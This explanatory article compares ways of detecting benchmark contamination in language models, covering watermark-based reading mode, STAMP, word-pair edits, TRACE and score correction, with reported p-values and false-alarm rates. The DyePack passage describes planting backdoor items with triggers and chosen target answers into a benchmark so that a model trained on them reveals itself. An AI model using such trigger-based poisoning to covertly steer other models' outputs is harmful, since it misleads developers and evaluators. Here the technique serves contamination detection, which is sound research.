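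The largest model in the benchmark experiments had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. Larger models memorised more from the same exposure, which is encouraging, but the trend comes from only one benchmark and three model sizes spanning a sevenfold range.

The length of training after contamination is a bigger uncertainty. The models trained for about another 2,500 steps, or 2.6 billion tokens, after the last contaminated batch. A commercial model may train on trillions more tokens after the benchmark questions, and the experiments don't show how much of the trace would survive. The timing of the contamination may also have helped detection. The researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, until step 5,000 and then lowered it, so the contaminated batches fell around the peak.

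Real contamination would also differ from these runs, in which every question appeared equally often, in batches that contained nothing else. On the web, one question might appear in fifty places and another nowhere, and other text would surround each copy. A partial leak would give the tester fewer contaminated tokens, and the clean ones would dilute the result. If a model had trained on only half the questions, the excess of green predictions across the whole benchmark would be about half as large, and detecting it would take about four times as many tokens.

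The models also had no further training after they learned to predict web text. Developers normally fine-tune a model to follow instructions and often train it further on tasks with rewards, and outsiders usually get to test only the finished model. This later training changes the model's predictions and might weaken the trace. The *TextSeal* experiment doesn't show whether it does, because the watermarked text came last in training.

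Researchers could answer most of these questions with larger training runs. Each 1-billion-parameter model took about three hours to train on 64 graphics processors, which is little compute by industry standards. Meta's *Post-hoc LLM watermarking toolkit* includes code for training models with deliberate contamination, so other groups can repeat the experiment with larger models and longer training.

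## Tests by other research groups and competing ways to mark a benchmark

Two other research groups have run reading mode on models they contaminated themselves. Both were promoting their own methods, and both tested reading mode with a weaker watermark and smaller benchmarks than Sander and colleagues had used. Their experiments show how reading mode performs under harder conditions, but they aren't entirely fair comparisons.

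### Comparing a public version with private ones

The first rival method is STAMP, which Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi describe in *STAMP Your Content*. The makers of a benchmark have a language model rewrite each question several times, each time with a different watermark key. They publish one version and keep the others private. To test a model, they measure its perplexity on every version, a number that is lower the better the model predicts the text. For each question, they calculate

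*d* = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions.

A clean model should predict the public versions about as well as the others, so *d* should average about zero. A model that trained on the public versions predicts them better, which makes the average negative. A t-test, which compares the average with the spread of the individual differences, gives the p-value.

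The private versions solve a problem with membership inference by giving the tester comparable text that the model can't have seen. The watermark's only role is to make the versions differ, so the suspect model can have any tokenizer. But the tester still needs grey-box access to see the probabilities the model gives to the text.

Rastogi and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on 6.7 billion tokens that included 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each question appeared only once. The p-values were 7 × 10^-4 on MMLU, 3 × 10^-4 on ARC-Challenge, 1 × 10^-4 on the trivia quiz TriviaQA and 7 × 10^-6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers rewrote the questions without a watermark, the p-values were about 20 to 200 times higher.

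They also compared STAMP with reading mode. This time they put four copies of each question into 2 billion tokens of training text and used a watermark strength of δ = 2. Reading mode did not detect the contamination, with p-values of 0.61 on ARC-Challenge and 0.13 on MMLU. STAMP's p-values were so small that the researchers reported them as zero.

The rephrasing model doesn't explain the missed detection, since it was the same 8-billion-parameter Llama that Sander and colleagues used, with the same sampling settings. The tokenizer might explain it, but Rastogi and colleagues don't name the model they contaminated. If it was Pythia, whose tokenizer differs from Llama's, many of its predictions wouldn't have matched the green lists.

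The size of the benchmarks probably explains most of it. In the experiments by Sander and colleagues, four contaminations at δ = 4 raised the green share to only about 50.5% or 50.6%. A thousand questions contain about 40,000 tokens, of which perhaps 17,000 would remain once repeats are removed. With that many tokens, the same green shares would give p-values between 0.06 and 0.10, so reading mode would probably have missed the contamination even with the stronger watermark. Four contaminations also meant about eight passes over each question, twice as many as in this comparison.

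Rastogi and colleagues say their result agrees with the original paper, which they read as needing around 16 repetitions. But Sander and colleagues clearly detected contamination after four repetitions of MMLU*, which is much longer.

STAMP still seems to need less exposure than reading mode. One likely reason is that it uses more of the information in the model's predictions. If training raises the probability of a question's next word from 5% to 10%, the model's top prediction usually stays the same, so reading mode misses the change. But the change lowers the perplexity, which STAMP measures.

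### False alarms in STAMP

STAMP can raise more false alarms than its p-values imply. Huang and colleagues ran the test on clean models with 1,000 random sets of keys. At a threshold of 0.05, the false-alarm rate on MMLU reached 0.158, about three times the intended rate. The original version of STAMP also limits the influence of extreme differences, which pushed the false-alarm rate above the threshold for every model and dataset they tried.

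One set of keys covers the whole benchmark, so if the public key happens to favour phrases that language models find easy to predict, *d* shifts in the same direction for many questions. The t-test assumes the questions are independent, which makes this shift look like evidence of training. Rastogi and colleagues had checked five clean models on six datasets and found no p-value below 0.12, but with only one released version per dataset, they were unlikely to encounter a key with this bias.

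The false-alarm rate would be about 0.158 if the test statistic varied about 1.6 times as much as the t-test assumes. If it varied that much in the Pythia experiment too, the p-value would rise from 7 × 10^-4 to about 0.03 on MMLU, and from 7 × 10^-6 to about 0.004 on GSM8K. Those values would still be evidence of contamination, but much weaker. Benchmark makers could avoid the problem by choosing at random, separately for each question, which version to publish, so that lucky and unlucky wordings would tend to cancel out.

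### Reading mode on fine-tuned models

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues published a larger comparison. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with three passes over the questions. They used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The table shows reading mode's median p-values over five runs.

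| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 8 × 10^-9 | 1 × 10^-8 | 8 × 10^-10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.003 | 1 × 10^-4 | 6 × 10^-6 |

The watermark strength was only δ = 1, compared with δ = 4 in the main results of Sander and colleagues. Reading mode still gave overwhelming evidence on LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight times as many parameters as the largest model in the original experiments. However, detection was easier than it would be after ordinary training, because the model was fine-tuned only on benchmark questions and tested immediately afterwards.

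The results also suggest that the procedure for models with a different tokenizer works. Google's Gemma models split text differently from the Llama model that rephrased the questions, but reading mode still found clear evidence in Gemma-2-9B. Reading mode did worst on LLaMA-3.2-3B, which shares the rephrasing model's tokenizer, and the paper doesn't explain why. Smaller models memorise less, but size can't be the whole reason, because Gemma-2-2B is smaller still and gave stronger evidence.

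At a threshold of 0.01, reading mode detected contamination in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and STAMP in 3. Rastogi and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Neither group had much incentive to find the best settings for a competitor's method, so the ranking could change again with a stronger watermark or a longer benchmark.

### Detecting contamination from generated text

Reading mode and STAMP both require grey-box access. Huang and colleagues designed their own method for models that return only text:

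1. The benchmark's makers secretly draw 250 random pairs of words from those that are fairly common in the questions.
2. When a question contains one word of a pair, GPT-5 judges whether the other would fit without changing the meaning. If it wouldn't, GPT-5 judges whether a synonym could replace the word already there. It then makes the edits. After three rounds, the paired words appear together more often than before.
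3. The tester asks the suspect model 20,000 times to write a question.
4. For every possible pair of words, secret or not, software measures how strongly the two words go together in the model's questions. It then checks whether this exceeds their association in the original benchmark by a set amount.
5. The tester compares the share of secret pairs that pass this check with the share of all other pairs.

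Suppose there are *N* possible pairs, of which *K* pass the check. For a clean model, the *d* secret pairs are a random draw from the *N*, so the number of secret pairs among the *K* follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. In one test of LLaMA-3-8B on MMLU, the share of secret pairs that passed was 7 percentage points higher than the share of other pairs that did, with a p-value of 6 × 10^-4.

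The calculation doesn't assume that tokens are independent, so it avoids the problem that repeated phrases cause for reading mode. An unlucky key could still cause false alarms, as in reading mode.

The median p-value was below 0.01 for all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On LLaMA-3-8B, reading mode gave much stronger evidence than the word-pair test on every benchmark, but the word-pair test did better on the other three models. At a threshold of 0.05, the word-pair test detected contamination in 58 of the 60 runs. The green-list test for generated text detected it in only 10, and about 3 detections would be expected by chance.

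The researchers also diluted the ARC-Challenge questions with abstracts of scientific papers. When the questions made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning text, the test still detected contamination in all four models at the 0.05 threshold. At 0.7%, it detected contamination only in the two larger models. They didn't test contamination during a model's initial training, where benchmark questions would be a far smaller share of the text.

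*Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes another method for generated text. The method rewrites the data with the SynthID watermark and scores only the positions where the next word is uncertain. It detected contamination on all four datasets in the paper's own experiments, but succeeded in 36 of 60 runs in the comparison by Huang and colleagues.

*DyePack* (2025) takes a different approach and adds backdoor items to the benchmark, each with a trigger and a randomly chosen target answer. A model that trained on these items tends to give the target answer when it sees the trigger. With ten possible answers, a clean model would match at least seven of eight random targets with probability

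8 × 0.1^7 × 0.9 + 0.1^8 = 7.3 × 10^-7,

which equals the false-alarm rate the paper reports for the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Because the mark is in the answers, this approach could catch a developer who trains a model only to predict answers, which reading mode can't. But it would miss a leak that contained only the questions.

### Damaged questions behind stable scores

Huang and colleagues also checked whether rewriting a question changed its correct answer, using another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to compare each rewritten question with the original. It classified the answer as unchanged for 82% of MMLU questions after green-list rephrasing and 96% after the word-pair edits. On the two ARC benchmarks, the figures were 91% and 92% for green lists, and 96% and 97% for word pairs.

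Despite this, green-list rephrasing changed the MMLU scores of five models by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. The average understates the damage to stronger models because it includes weak models, which already scored close to the 25% expected from guessing and could not fall much further. The strongest model on MMLU, Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, fell from 70.6% to 66.8%.

If 18% of the questions had become unanswerable, Qwen should have lost about 0.18 × (70.6 − 25) = 8.2 points. It lost 3.8, so the judge was probably too strict, or Qwen could often still pick the right option. By the same calculation, though, a loss of 3.8 points would mean that about 8% of the questions had become unanswerable.

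Such damage can also distort comparisons between good models. Qwen led Gemma-2-9B by 2.7 points on the original MMLU questions and tied with it on the rewritten ones, although chance could explain much of that change. When Rastogi and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model for rephrasing, however, five models from four developers kept the same order on all four benchmarks, though some gaps between them changed by several points.

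The watermark is probably not the main cause of the damage. When the same 8-billion-parameter Llama rewrote the MMLU questions with SynthID, which is designed to distort text less, the judge found that only 84% of them kept the same answer. The word-pair method had the advantage of using GPT-5, a much stronger model, and of giving it the answer options and the correct answer so that it could check its edits. Benchmark makers who prefer green lists can't use GPT-5, because its interface doesn't let them alter the logits, but they could give the same information to a strong open-weight model.

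The word-pair edits can also make short questions awkward. For example, a question about what keeps the Moon in orbit became "Which is found by scientists to best describe what keeps the Moon circling Earth?" On the ARC benchmarks, the judge rated the word-pair versions less fluent than the green-list ones.

### Edits to leaked questions

Text often changes when it is copied onto web pages. To test the effect, Huang and colleagues altered the watermarked questions before fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B on them. On ARC-Easy, randomly deleting 30% of the words raised reading mode's average p-value from 5 × 10^-9 to 0.06. Replacing 30% of the words with synonyms raised it to 8 × 10^-4, and inserting emoji raised it to 0.02. The word-pair test gave a weaker result on the unaltered questions, 5 × 10^-6, but its p-value stayed below 0.01 after all three kinds of edit.

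With a window of two tokens, the model can learn the original preference only where a token and both of its predecessors survive. If each has a 70% chance of surviving, all three survive about 0.7³ = 34% of the time. Cutting the trace to a third of its strength would raise the p-value to about 0.03, close to what the researchers found.

Few accidental copies would lose 30% of their words, so this is a severe test. If an editor changed 5% of the words, about 86% of the three-token sequences would survive, and the evidence would weaken only a little. Sander and colleagues didn't design the method to withstand deliberate rewording, which could weaken the evidence much more.

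### Adoption

No benchmark maker appears to have released a benchmark with a green-list watermark. Many older benchmarks lack even a canary, a unique string that helps developers filter a benchmark out of their training data. *Excess Separability* notes that ARC, MMLU, MATH and HellaSwag (a test of common-sense sentence completion) don't have one. The paper also recommends that makers hold back a random share of the questions when they release a benchmark. Testers could later compare a model's results on the published and unpublished questions without rewriting any of them.

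### Correcting an inflated score

Even a very low p-value can't be used to work out what a contaminated model would have scored without the leak. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate that score. The developer adds some test questions to the training data a known number of times. After training, the developer compares how well the model predicts these questions with how well it predicts questions it never saw. The developer can then use this comparison to convert the model's predictions on any other question into a probability that the question was contaminated.

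The most accurate of their methods in most settings also uses a second language model to estimate how hard each question is. The corrected score for a question is

*c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *y*,

where *c* is the estimated probability that the question was contaminated, *q* is the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without contamination, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers correctly, but *c* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.4, it gets 0.46 points instead of 1.

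Wei and colleagues tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether their training data included test questions. They simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated, and compared the estimates with the clean model's score. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Contaminated questions | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
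| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies each | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies each | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies each | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies each | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when heavy contamination affects questions at random. It makes the estimate much worse when only easy questions leaked, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. It removes about half of the error when only hard questions leaked.

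About ten added examples are enough to estimate *c*, but estimating *q* takes several hundred clean questions. The experiments cover only exact copies of questions, so it is unclear how well the correction would work for reworded ones. The correction also requires the developer to cooperate before training begins.
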